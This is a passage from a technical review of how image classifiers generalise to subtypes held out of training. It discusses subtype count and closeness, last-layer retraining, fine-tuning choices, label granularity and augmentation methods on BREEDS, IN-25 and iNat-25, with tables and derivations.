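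| Cat | 5 | 89.7 | 67.0 | 22.7 |
| Utensil | 5 | 80.7 | 34.7 | 46.0 |
| Aquatic mammal | 3 | 90.0 | 43.0 | 47.0 |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0 | 5.3 | 90.7 |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3 | 19.3 | 69.0 |
| Beverage | 1 | 92.0 | 32.7 | 59.3 |
| Fungus | 1 | 70.9 | 17.3 | 53.6 |

Across all 25 categories, the rank correlation between the number of seen subtypes and the gap is about −0.8, where −1 would mean that a category with more seen subtypes always had a smaller gap. The gap averages 64 points for the five categories with three or fewer seen subtypes and 7 points for the five with 27 or more.

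Even categories with the same number of seen subtypes can have very different gaps. Fish, hoofed animals and vegetables each have 11, but their gaps range from 13 to 44 points. Each accuracy is measured on about 300 pictures, which gives a standard error of at most three points, so the choice of test pictures can't explain differences this large.

Because the test sets are balanced, bears count as much as dogs in the overall gap of 30 points. Weighting each category by its number of seen subtypes would reduce the gap to about 14 points. Equal weighting is better for finding weaknesses, but someone whose users mostly photograph dogs would see far fewer errors than you would expect from the average.

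### The controlled experiment

Comparing categories can't show that more subtypes cause a smaller gap, because the categories also differ in other ways. The network trained on roughly 150,000 pictures of dogs and only 2,600 of bears. The network might do well on dogs because of the extra pictures, regardless of how many breeds they show.

The imbalance also affects how the network handles doubtful pictures. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that has learned the training data correctly compares "bear" and "dog" as follows:

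$$\frac{P(\text{bear} \mid x)}{P(\text{dog} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{bear})}{p(x \mid \text{dog})} \times \frac{2}{117}.$$

A picture has to fit "bear" more than 58 times as well as "dog" before the two labels are equally probable. A picture of a kind of bear seen in training probably exceeds that ratio easily, but a picture of an unseen kind may not. The network learned this bias in training, so using equal numbers of test pictures for each category doesn't remove it.

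Su and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that removed most of these differences. They trained ResNet-50 on one, two, three or four seen subtypes per category and kept the number of training pictures per category fixed, so adding subtypes meant fewer pictures of each.

| Seen subtypes per category | Seen accuracy (%) | Unseen accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8 | 26.1 | 53.7 | 3.7 |
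| 2 | 85.2 | 35.9 | 49.3 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 85.8 | 45.8 | 40.0 | 3.8 |

Training on four subtypes instead of one raised accuracy on unseen subtypes by 19.7 points and narrowed the gap by 13.7 points. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of categories, because neither extra pictures nor a larger share of the training set can explain the improvement. It also improves on the 2018 CIFAR-100 test, in which networks that trained on more subtypes also trained on more pictures.

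The error ratio barely changed, since errors fell by 30% on seen subtypes and 27% on unseen ones. The rise in seen accuracy is odd, because recognising one kind of bird should be easier than recognising four. The network may have learned better features from the variety, or the subtypes used in the first run may have been hard.

A simple model helps to judge the size of the gain on unseen subtypes. Suppose a network recognises an unseen subtype only if it resembles at least one seen subtype, and each seen subtype offers an independent chance $q$ of a resemblance. With $k$ seen subtypes,

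$$a_U(k) = 1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

The result for one subtype gives $q = 0.261$, from which the model predicts 45% for two subtypes, 60% for three and 70% for four. The measured accuracies were much lower, possibly because seen subtypes overlap, so training on a second kind of duck does little to help a network recognise an owl. Having fewer pictures per subtype may also have lowered accuracy.

The last step, from three subtypes to four, added only 1.4 points. With one reported run at each setting, it's hard to know whether the benefit was levelling off or the fourth subtypes were unhelpful choices. Five categories in IN-25 also have fewer than four seen subtypes, and Su and colleagues don't explain how they handled those. They suggest extending the experiment beyond four subtypes, which would help with both problems.

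### Big cats and their rivals

In the experiment, networks with three seen subtypes per category recognised 44.4% of unseen pictures on average, and those with two recognised 35.9%. These averages are a rough baseline for individual categories in the main test. Aquatic mammals, with three seen subtypes, scored 43.0%, close to the average. Big cats also had three but scored 5.3%, and bears, with two, scored 19.3%. The comparison is inexact because the main test used different amounts of training data, but the 39-point shortfall for big cats needs another explanation.

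The most likely explanation is that "cat" is also among the 25 categories. A picture of an unfamiliar feline can fit either "cat" or "big cat", and the network had trained on five kinds of cat but only three of big cat. Some of the unseen big cats make the choice harder, since a tiger cub looks more like a house cat than an adult tiger does. The network's average confidence on the unseen big cats was roughly 86%, so it was confidently putting the pictures in the wrong category rather than guessing among the 25 labels.

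Other categories with large gaps are also similar to another category, as vegetables are to fruit and utensils are to appliances. But having a similar category doesn't always reduce accuracy much. Amphibians and reptiles look fairly similar, and the network still recognised at least 82% of the unseen pictures in each.

Su and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the network chose, so the role of "cat" is still a guess. An easy test, requiring no new training, would be to rescore the saved predictions and accept "cat" as a correct answer for big cats. A jump in accuracy would mean the network had learned what felines look like and failed only at the boundary between the two categories; otherwise, the problem would be more basic. Big cats are one category of 25, so eliminating their gap completely would reduce the average gap by only 3.6 points.

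### Are the counts right?

As with bears and insects, IN-25 has fewer seen subtypes of big cats and fungi than ImageNet-1K has classes. IN-25 has three seen big cats, compared with six in ImageNet-1K (lion, tiger, leopard, snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah). It has one seen fungus, compared with seven in ImageNet-1K, including agaric, bolete and stinkhorn.

The published numbers suggest that the low counts are correct and that the networks did not train on all these classes. The counts add up to the stated total of 383, and the size of the training set fits that total. The fungus result also supports the low counts, because an accuracy of 70.9% is impossible on 300 pictures: 212 correct answers would give 70.7% and 213 would give 71.0%. The test set therefore had fewer than 300 pictures of seen fungi, as one would expect if they all came from a single class, whereas seven classes could easily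 have supplied 300. If the networks had trained on all these classes, the link between the number of seen subtypes and the gap would be weaker than it looks, because big cats and fungi would have a moderate number of seen subtypes and still do terribly.

So the networks probably trained on very few kinds of bear, big cat and fungus, and the link between the number of seen subtypes and the gap still holds. If the missing classes were among the unseen subtypes, the network may have failed on ordinary lions and cheetahs, not just on cubs and hybrids. If they were in neither the seen nor the unseen group, adding them to the training set would be a good way to test whether a few more subtypes can improve results on a category where the network fails. The subtype lists that Su and colleagues released should show which is the case.

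### Ranking new concepts by distance

Each extra seen subtype also makes it more likely that an unseen subtype has a close relative in the training set. Adding seen subtypes may therefore help largely because it increases closeness, which researchers can study separately from number.

The closeness of two concepts can be measured by how narrow the most specific category they share is. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* uses this measure in its ImageNet-CoG benchmark, which orders new concepts by their distance from the ImageNet-1K classes.

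1. **Filter the concepts.** They start from ImageNet-21K and remove the ImageNet-1K classes, all ancestors of those classes, everything under "person", and any concept with fewer than 782 pictures. They also drop concepts that contain other remaining concepts, and 70 that they judged offensive or too vague. This leaves 5,146.
2. **Score each concept** by its similarity to the closest ImageNet-1K class.
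3. **Cut the ranking into five levels** of 1,000 concepts each, from the closest (level 1) to the most distant (level 5).
4. **Train a new last layer for each level.** The backbone is pretrained on ImageNet-1K and stays frozen. Each concept supplies up to 1,300 training pictures and another 50 for testing.

The score in the second step is called Lin similarity. Let $p(c)$ be the share of all concepts in the taxonomy that fall under concept $c$, and let $IC(c) = -\log p(c)$ be its information content, which is high for specific concepts and zero for the one at the top. If $m$ is the most specific concept that contains both $c_1$ and $c_2$, then

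$$\text{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2\,IC(m)}{IC(c_1) + IC(c_2)}.$$

For example, a taxonomy of 1,000 concepts might include 200 carnivores, 10 of which are cats. Two breeds of cat share the concept "cat", so their similarity is $\log 100 / \log 1000 = 0.67$. A breed of cat and a breed of dog share only "carnivore", so their similarity is $\log 5 / \log 1000 = 0.23$.

WordNet's uneven level of detail affects Lin similarity. If 100 of the carnivores were dogs, two breeds of dog would have a similarity of only 0.33, half that of two breeds of cat, because WordNet lists more dogs. Lin similarity is therefore a better guide to closeness on average than for any particular pair.

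#### What the benchmark found

The researchers tested 31 networks, and all became less accurate with each step away from ImageNet-1K. The table gives accuracies for three networks of similar size. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, and DINO here means a ResNet-50 trained on unlabeled ImageNet-1K images.

| Network | ImageNet-1K (%) | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 59.0 |
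| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 59.1 |
| DINO | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 63.2 |

ResNet-50 lost 7.9 points between ImageNet-1K and level 1. Some of that loss arose because the backbone had been trained to separate the ImageNet-1K classes. The further loss of 8.9 points between levels 1 and 3 is better evidence about the effect of distance, because the backbone had not been trained on any of the concepts on those levels.

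Distance also changed how the networks compared. DeiT-S was 3.8 points better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K but only 0.1 points better on level 3. DINO went from one point below ResNet-50 to 4.2 points above it. CutMix, a training method that pastes parts of one image into another, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 75.8% to 78.3% but lowered it on level 2 from 63.1% to 58.5%. Higher accuracy on familiar classes is therefore a poor guide to how useful a network's features will be for distant ones.

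The distant concepts might be harder to tell apart regardless of what the network had trained on. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned all of ResNet-50 on each level and compared it with the frozen version. The frozen features fell further behind as distance increased, which suggests that at least part of the decline comes from the distance itself. The researchers also used a language model trained on Wikipedia to reorder the concepts by the similarity of their written descriptions. WordNet's ordering produced a steeper decline, so its links contain useful information about appearance, despite their faults.

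#### How it differs from a hold-out test

ImageNet-CoG measures how useful a network's features are for new concepts. It trains a new last layer on hundreds of pictures of every new concept, then tests whether that layer can pick the exact concept from a list of 1,000. These losses are therefore not seen-unseen gaps, because they don't show whether the network would put new concepts in the right broad category without further training.

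The results with very little training data are a bit closer to a hold-out test, in which the last layer has no chance to adapt to the new concepts. With one training picture per concept, ResNet-50 scored 45.0% on ImageNet-1K and 16.7% on level 3, so it kept 37% of its accuracy. With all the training pictures, it kept 78%. Accuracy therefore fell much more with distance when the last layer had little data to adapt to the new concepts.

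### Easier and harder splits of the same categories

In an appendix, Santurkar and colleagues test how closeness affects the gap by comparing the random splits of the standard BREEDS tasks with two other ways of dividing the subtypes into seen and held-out groups.

- In the easier split, seen and unseen subtypes have a parent in common in the corrected WordNet hierarchy.
- In the harder split, the two groups are as far apart in the hierarchy as the researchers could arrange.

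Suppose the category "carnivore" contains two types of dog and two types of cat. An easy split trains the network on one type of dog and one type of cat, then tests it on the other two. A hard split trains it on both types of dog and tests it on both types of cat. Both splits have two seen and two unseen subtypes, so the number of subtypes can't explain a difference in the results.

Networks did about equally well on seen subtypes under all the splits, but their accuracy on unseen subtypes varied a great deal and was considerably lower for the hardest split. The results are in charts, without printed numbers. The unseen subtypes differed between splits, but those in the harder splits were not much harder in themselves. When Santurkar and colleagues retrained the last layer on pictures of the unseen subtypes, accuracy on those subtypes was similar for every split. The harder splits therefore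 lowered accuracy mainly because the network had trained only on distantly related subtypes.

This is the clearest evidence that closeness matters. It also shows that the designer of a hold-out test could make the same network look robust or fragile without changing the categories or the number of subtypes.

The number and closeness of seen subtypes can also have opposite effects on the gap. Entity-13 has broader categories than Entity-30, so its unseen subtypes tend to be more distant from the seen ones, but it has ten seen subtypes per category, compared with four in Entity-30. In the 2020 experiments, ResNet-18 had a gap of 29.4 points on Entity-13 and 37.9 on Entity-30. The larger number of subtypes may have outweighed the greater distance, but accuracies on different BREEDS tasks aren't directly comparable, so these results can't confirm that.

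### Thousands of species: a gap of 7 to 13 points

The smallest gaps in the 2026 study were on iNat-25, the wildlife test whose categories are 25 biological orders, such as beetles. It has 3,427 seen species and the same number of unseen ones. ResNet-50 scored 76.2% on seen species and 63.6% on unseen ones, a gap of 12.6 points. Across the five networks, the gap ranged from 7.4 to 12.8 points.

This is expected if the number and closeness of seen subtypes both matter. An order in iNat-25 has 137 seen species on average, compared with about 15 seen subtypes per category in IN-25 and two in Living-17 and Nonliving-26. With so many species in training, an unseen beetle is likely to have a seen relative in the same family or even the same genus.

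But iNat-25 differs from the ImageNet tests in several other ways, and some of these could also affect the gap:

- **Training pictures.** Each seen species has 50, whereas each seen subtype in IN-25 has about 1,280. A network with few pictures per species may have less opportunity to rely on details of individual species.
- **Categories.** Biologists define orders by ancestry, while the ImageNet categories mix animals with objects that people group by use.
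- **The split.** Su and colleagues divided the species within a single collection. In IN-25, the seen and unseen subtypes differ in whether ImageNet-1K's creators chose them, and the labels may differ in quality too.
- **Accuracy on seen subtypes.** ResNet-50 scored 76.2% on seen species but 91.0% on the seen subtypes of IN-25, so it had less accuracy to lose.

The lower starting accuracy on iNat-25 can't explain most of the difference between the two gaps. ResNet-50 lost a third of its accuracy on IN-25. The same proportional loss on iNat-25 would have produced a gap of about 25 points, twice what Su and colleagues measured.

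The small gap also seems less surprising given the results within IN-25. The five IN-25 categories with 27 or more seen subtypes have an average gap of 7 points, so a category with many seen subtypes can have a small gap even with ImageNet pictures and labels, without wildlife photographs or biological orders. But those five categories also have the most training pictures, so we can't tell from them how much of the small gap is due to the number of subtypes.

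iNaturalist would be a good place to separate the two influences, because its species have a biological family tree. A researcher could keep the number of seen species fixed and compare unseen species that have a seen relative in the same genus with those whose closest seen relative is only in the same family or order. Su and colleagues point out that the data allow this kind of comparison, but they report only the overall accuracies. To study number by itself, the researcher could reduce the seen species in each order from 137 to 50, 10 and 2 while keeping the total number of training pictures the same. With only 50 training pictures per species, the two-species version would need extra pictures from the full iNaturalist collection, which has 2.7 million.

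## Where in the network the failure lies, and which training changes help

Training on more subtypes helps, but no dataset will cover them all. So researchers have also studied which part of a network fails on an unseen subtype, and whether different training methods make the failure less common.

A network that learned "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears can misclassify a polar bear for two reasons. Its earlier layers may not detect any features that polar bears share with other bears, so the last layer has no useful features to classify it by. Or the earlier layers may detect the muzzle and round ears, but the last layer gives most of its weight to dark fur, because dark fur was enough to identify the bears in training. Replacing a badly weighted last layer takes little compute, but fixing poor features means retraining much of the network.

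### Retraining only the last layer

Santurkar and colleagues tested which of these two failures occurs on the BREEDS tasks. They trained a network on the seen subtypes, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on labelled pictures of the unseen subtypes. They then measured accuracy on new pictures of those subtypes. Accuracy should recover if the features contain what the task needs, but retraining the last layer can't restore it otherwise.

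Let $a_R$ be the accuracy on unseen subtypes after this retraining, and let $a_T$ be the accuracy of a network trained on those subtypes from the start. The accuracy lost by training on other subtypes then splits into two parts:

$$a_T - a_U = \underbrace{(a_R - a_U)}_{\text{last layer}} + \underbrace{(a_T - a_R)}_{\text{features}}.$$

The paper shows $a_T$ only in charts, where it is higher than $a_R$. Accuracy on seen subtypes is a fair substitute for $a_T$, because the random split should make seen and unseen subtypes about equally hard. The last column of the table uses this substitute to calculate how much of the gap the new last layer recovered.

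| Task | Network | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Unseen, last layer retrained (%) | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | ResNet-18 | 90.9 | 61.5 | 76.7 | 52% |
| Entity-13 | ResNet-50 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 | 58% |
| Entity-30 | ResNet-18 | 87.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 61% |
| Entity-30 | ResNet-50 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 | 69% |
| Living-17 | ResNet-18 | 92.0 | 58.2 | 83.4 | 74% |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 | 81% |
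| Nonliving-26 | ResNet-18 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 73.5 | 68% |
| Nonliving-26 | ResNet-50 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 | 75% |

Replacing the last layer recovered between half and four fifths of the gap, so both the last layer and the features it receives contribute to the failure. For ResNet-50, a gap of 6 to 12 points remained, which only better features could close.

In the table, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were equally accurate on unseen subtypes in Living-17 and Nonliving-26 before retraining, but afterwards ResNet-50 was about three points ahead on both. ResNet-50 had apparently learned more useful features, but these did not raise its accuracy on unseen subtypes when the last layer was trained on the seen ones.

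The recovered share doesn't show that most of the gap is easy to close, because the new last layer learned from all the training pictures of the unseen subtypes, roughly 44,000 of them on Living-17. Given pictures of polar bears labelled "bear", it could learn that white fur also means "bear", which is no more general than the old rule about dark fur. The recovered share is an upper limit on what a better last layer could achieve without those pictures. Santurkar and colleagues also picked the best of 13 learning rates by test accuracy, which slightly inflates the result. They don't report whether the retrained layer still recognised sloth bears, and a single last layer may not classify both the original and the unseen subtypes as well as two separate layers would.

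A stricter version would retrain the last layer on some of the unseen subtypes and test it on the rest. In Living-17, for example, it could retrain on polar bears and test on brown bears. Any recovery would have to come from features that both kinds of bear share.

### Which layers to change when a few labelled pictures are available

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, compared retraining the last layer with changing other parts of the network, using far fewer pictures. Their experiment on Living-17 and Entity-30 had four steps.

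1. Start with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and train it on the seen subtypes.
2. Collect 50 labelled pictures per category from the unseen subtypes, which makes 850 for Living-17 and 1,500 for Entity-30.
3. Fine-tune one block of layers on these pictures and keep the rest of the network frozen. Repeat for each of the four blocks and for the last layer.
4. Test each version on other pictures of the unseen subtypes.

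The table gives average accuracy on unseen subtypes over three runs.

| Part fine-tuned on the unseen subtypes | Living-17 (%) | Entity-30 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 58.6 |
| Whole network | 92.8 | 79.3 |
| Best single part | 93.2 | 81.2 |
| Whole network, with a separate learning rate for each set of weights | 93.5 | 80.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having the pictures at all. Fine-tuning the whole network on them raised accuracy by 12 points on Living-17 and 21 on Entity-30. Choosing the best part added only 0.4 points on Living-17, which is within the noise, and 1.9 on Entity-30. The method in the last row saves the trouble of trying each part in turn. For each set of weights $\theta$ with gradient $g$, it calculates

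$$\text{RGN} = \frac{\|g\|_2}{\|\theta\|_2}$$

and gives a higher learning rate to weights with a higher ratio, since a large gradient suggests that the new pictures call for a change there.

The choice of layers mattered much more when Lee and colleagues started from CLIP's vision transformer. The next table shows that model's accuracy on the unseen subtypes of Living-17.

| Part fine-tuned | Accuracy (%) |
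|---|---|
| None | 65.6 |
| First layers | 74.6 |
| Block 1 | 75.3 |
| Block 2 | 81.6 |
| Block 3 | 86.1 |
| Block 4 | 82.9 |
| Last layers | 72.6 |
| Whole network | 77.3 |

Fine-tuning only block 3 gained 20.5 points, while fine-tuning only the last layers gained just 7. Lee and colleagues argue that a new subtype mainly changes features of intermediate complexity. A polar bear has the same kinds of edges and colours as other animals, which the first layers detect, and a muzzle still counts as evidence for "bear" in the last layer, so the layers in between have to change. Fine-tuning the whole network may do worse because 850 pictures are too few to adjust so many weights without spoiling some that were already good.

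This seems to conflict with the BREEDS result, where retraining the last layer alone closed most of the gap. But Santurkar and colleagues retrained that layer on about 50 times as many pictures. Before that, their networks had learned only from the seen subtypes, while CLIP had trained on a very large collection of web pictures. Because of these differences, the two experiments can't show which part of a network usually causes the failure.

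#### Can the best layer to fine-tune reveal the faulty one?

Lee and colleagues also tested the method on faults whose location they knew. They added noise to the weights in one part of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and then fine-tuned each part in turn. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Part fine-tuned | Noise in block 1 (%) | Noise in block 2 (%) | Noise in block 3 (%) | Noise in last layer (%) |
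|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |

Fine-tuning the damaged part restored accuracy to about 92% every time. When the damage was in a block, fine-tuning any other single part worked much less well. But when the noise was in the last layer, fine-tuning block 3 worked as well as fine-tuning the last layer itself, because a block can adjust its output to suit a faulty layer after it. So if fine-tuning a part in the middle of a network restores accuracy, that is only weak evidence that the fault was in that part.

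Failed repairs can help locate the problem. On Living-17, fine-tuning CLIP's last layers scored 13.5 points lower than fine-tuning block 3. If the failure had been confined to the last layers, the two should have worked about equally well. At least part of the problem was therefore probably in the features, although the shortage of pictures may also have limited how well the last layers could be fine-tuned.

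These results are limited evidence about unseen subtypes, for two reasons. The pretrained ResNet-50 had already trained on labelled ImageNet pictures of every "unseen" subtype, which helps to explain why it reached 80.7% on Living-17 before any fine-tuning on those subtypes, compared with 58.2% for the ResNet-50 trained from scratch. And once a network has trained on 50 pictures per category from the new subtypes, they are no longer unseen. The experiment measures how well a network learns new subtypes from a small number of labelled pictures, which is useful to anyone who can collect and label a few hundred. Lee and colleagues don't report what happened to accuracy on the original subtypes.

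### Fine-tuning without pictures of the unseen subtypes

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared three ways to adapt a pretrained network to the broad categories. They fine-tuned the whole network, trained only a new last layer, or trained a new last layer and then fine-tuned the whole network. They used the seen subtypes for training and the unseen ones only for evaluation.

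| Method | Living-17 seen (%) | Living-17 unseen (%) | Entity-30 seen (%) | Entity-30 unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 97.1 | 77.8 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| Last layer only | 96.5 | 82.2 | 90.6 | 63.2 |
| Last layer, then whole network | 97.8 | 82.6 | 93.7 | 62.3 |

Fine-tuning the whole network gave better results on seen subtypes than training only the last layer, but its results on unseen subtypes were worse, by 4.4 points on Living-17 and 2.5 on Entity-30. The two-step method was best or tied for best on seen subtypes. On unseen subtypes, it kept all of last-layer training's advantage over full fine-tuning on Living-17 and more than half of it on Entity-30.

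#### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a theory they call feature distortion. Training the whole network changes the features of pictures like those in the training set more than the features of other pictures. The last layer adapts to the features that changed more and no longer suits the rest.

In a numerical version of their two-dimensional example, the correct answer is $y = x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained network computes a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the feature already equals $y$. The last layer multiplies this feature by a number $v$ that starts at 0. Every training example has $x_2 = 0$, just as no training picture shows a polar bear.

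- **Last layer only.** Training raises $v$ to 1, and the network is then correct for every value of $x_1$ and $x_2$.
- **Whole network.** Training changes $v$ and $b_1$ together and stops when $v\,b_1 = 1$. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ at its starting value of −1, so training ends at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The training data have no effect on $b_2$, which stays at 1. When $x_1 = 0$, the network predicts $0.79\,x_2$, which is 21% too low, even though it fits the training examples perfectly.
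- **Last layer, then whole network.** By the time the rest of the network starts to change, $v$ is already 1 and there is no error left to correct. The feature stays perfect.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether real features behave this way by measuring how far they moved during fine-tuning on Living-17. On average, the features moved 0.0188 for pictures of seen subtypes and 0.0167 for unseen ones. With the two-step method, they moved only 0.0011 and 0.0009.

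The difference between seen and unseen subtypes is in the direction the theory predicts, but only about 13%. In the example, the feature doesn't change in the direction missing from training. But real pictures of polar bears and black bears share a lot, so changing the features of one also changes those of the other. Distortion may still explain the loss of accuracy, since small changes in a harmful direction could be enough, but these distances don't establish that.

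The theory also depends on good pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues note that pretraining can produce such features if its pictures cover both the seen and the unseen groups. That exposure, however, weakens a hold-out test. They also found that fine-tuning the whole network can work better when the pretrained features are of lower quality. Their advice is therefore most relevant for adapting a large pretrained network, and less so for training a network from scratch.

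Changing the features hurt here but helped when Lee and colleagues did it, because they trained on pictures of unseen subtypes. The network can learn from those pictures how its features need to change. The training here used only pictures of seen subtypes, which can only adapt the features to those subtypes.

### Do subtype labels teach better features than broad labels?

Features also depend on the training labels. A network could be trained on specific labels such as "poodle" or broad ones such as "dog", and there are plausible arguments for both.

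A network trained on broad labels only needs to learn enough to separate the categories. If floppy ears distinguish the dogs in the training set from everything else, it can classify them without using their coats, tails or muzzles. With subtype labels, it must learn such details to tell a poodle from a terrier, and some of them may identify a Dalmatian as a dog.

Training on subtype labels rewards the network for finding differences between dogs, but the hold-out test depends on what dogs have in common. This training pushes the representations of poodles and terriers apart, and an unseen subtype such as the Dalmatian may not end up near either one. Training on broad labels rewards the network for giving all dogs similar representations.

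On CIFAR-100, the gap hardly changed when Su and colleagues trained networks on subtype labels, froze the weights, and fitted a new last layer for the broad categories. The table also includes their results for the BREEDS tasks, with all gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Network | Broad labels | Subtype labels first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 34.8 | 33.6 | −1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 0.0 |
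| Living-17 | AlexNet | 33.0 | 33.8 | +0.8 |
| Living-17 | ResNet-18 | 28.7 | 29.7 | +1.0 |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 32.4 | 31.6 | −0.8 |
| Living-17 | ViT-B/16 | 37.2 | 34.9 | −2.3 |
| Living-17 | ConvNeXt-T | 32.1 | 32.9 | +0.8 |
| Nonliving-26 | AlexNet | 35.9 | 38.6 | +2.7 |
| Nonliving-26 | ResNet-18 | 37.6 | 38.3 | +0.7 |
| Nonliving-26 | ResNet-50 | 38.6 | 38.2 | −0.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | ViT-B/16 | 32.9 | 30.2 | −2.7 |
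| Nonliving-26 | ConvNeXt-T | 38.0 | 36.2 | −1.8 |

Subtype labels narrowed the gap in six cases, widened it in five and left it unchanged in one. The average change was −0.3 points. ViT-B/16 improved by more than two points on both BREEDS tasks. This might be a real benefit for vision transformers, but with one run per setting it could also be chance.

Freezing the backbone probably doesn't distort this comparison much. A network trained on broad labels already has a last layer fitted to its features, so the two kinds of network differ mainly in the labels that shaped their features.

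The subtype labels were only slightly finer than the broad ones, though. The BREEDS networks learned 34 or 52 subtype labels instead of 17 or 26 broad ones, and the CIFAR-100 networks learned 60 instead of 20. The label "sloth bear" adds little information when the only other bear label is "black bear". A stronger test, which Su and colleagues did not run, would use iNat-25, where a network could learn thousands of species names instead of 25 orders, or IN-25, which has many kinds of dog.

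The closest thing to a test of training with finer labels is the pretrained ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes and had a slightly smaller gap on IN-25 than the network trained from scratch. It also had more than twice as many training pictures, so finer labels may not explain even this small improvement.

Training can also combine both kinds of label, for example by penalising a network more for calling a poodle a cat than for calling it a terrier. Su and colleagues cite several such methods. These make sense when wrong broad categories are serious errors, but the penalty applies only to pictures of seen subtypes. Most networks in the hold-out tests already choose the right broad category for 80% to 90% of those pictures, so there is no obvious reason a stronger penalty would help much with unseen subtypes.

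### Changing the training pictures

Another approach is to alter the training images so that the network can't rely on features that work only for the seen subtypes. Santurkar and colleagues tested four methods that other researchers had developed mainly to protect networks against noise and other image changes.

**Adversarial training** makes small changes to each picture that are as harmful as possible, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

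$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,j)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, j\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ measures the network's error on the broad category $j$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. This makes faint patterns that a tiny change can destroy useless for training.

**Random erasing** blanks out a rectangle covering 2% to 33% of the picture. A network that recognises bears only by their heads will fail whenever the rectangle covers the head, so it has to learn other features as well.

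**Gaussian noise** adds random variation to every pixel, which hides fine detail.

**Stylised training** repaints each picture in the style of an artwork. This changes the textures but keeps the shapes, so the network has to rely more on shape.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on Living-17. Relative accuracy is calculated from the first two columns.

| Training | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Relative accuracy | Unseen, last layer retrained (%) |
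|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0 | 58.2 | 0.63 | 83.4 |
| Random erasing | 93.1 | 59.6 | 0.64 | 85.1 |
| Adversarial ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) | 90.4 | 55.8 | 0.62 | 83.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.1 | 46.2 | 0.58 | 77.3 |
| Stylised | 79.2 | 44.0 | 0.55 | 72.7 |

Random erasing was the only method that helped in this case, and its 1.4-point gain was within the margin of error. None of the four methods improved unseen accuracy by more than that on any of the four BREEDS tasks. For ResNet-34, random erasing slightly reduced unseen accuracy on Entity-13 and Entity-30. By comparison, Su and colleagues gained nearly 20 points on IN-25 just by spreading the same number of pictures over more subtypes.

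Adversarial training had mixed results. Its best result was with ResNet-50 on Entity-13, where relative accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.70, but on Living-17 it lowered relative accuracy for both networks. Santurkar and colleagues take the results after retraining the last layer as a sign that adversarial training can produce better features. After this retraining, ResNet-50 with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ improved on all four tasks, by 0.8 to 2.3 points, but ResNet-18 got worse on all four. Perhaps only the larger network has enough capacity to resist adversarial changes and still learn what else it needs.

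Gaussian noise and stylised training substantially lowered accuracy on both seen and unseen subtypes in every task. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be important for recognising these categories, especially for unseen subtypes. That makes sense for animals, since members of a category often share fur, scales or feathers. But some of the damage, including on seen subtypes, probably occurred because the networks were trained on altered pictures and tested on ordinary ones. Santurkar and colleagues also did not thoroughly tune the strength of the methods, and they expect that a better-chosen amount of noise would do about as well as adversarial training.

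On Nonliving-26, stylised training lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on unseen subtypes from 41.9% to 30.6%. Accuracy on seen subtypes fell by more, so the gap between the two narrowed from 46.2 to 40.9 points, the largest reduction from any method on that task.

### Changing the network's layers during training

Shake-Shake regularisation, which the 2018 preprint tested on the Icons-50 subtypes, modifies the network rather than the pictures. It applies to networks such as ResNeXt, which process the same input in several parallel branches and add up the outputs. During training, Shake-Shake gives the branches random weights that keep changing, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one branch.

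It raised ResNeXt's accuracy on withheld subtypes from 60.0% to 63.6%, removing 9% of the errors. It also raised accuracy on icons in an unfamiliar style from 51.8% to 76.0%, removing half of them. The contrast was even sharper for multiscale networks, which process a picture at several levels of detail at once. One scored 65.1% on the unfamiliar style, compared with 48.5% for a similar DenseNet, but the two were less than one point apart on withheld subtypes.

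The last-layer experiments help explain this difference. An icon of a duck in a new style still has a duck's outline, so a network that relies less on colour and line thickness can recognise it from the ducks it has trained on. If all ducks are missing from training, the network has to learn from other birds which features matter, and making it less dependent on any single branch does not supply that information.

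## How confident classifiers are on unseen subtypes

Confidence here means the probability a classifier assigns to the category it predicts. No training method removes most of the errors on unseen subtypes, so it matters whether confidence is lower when the classifier is wrong. A wrong answer does less harm when confidence is low, because the user knows to check it.
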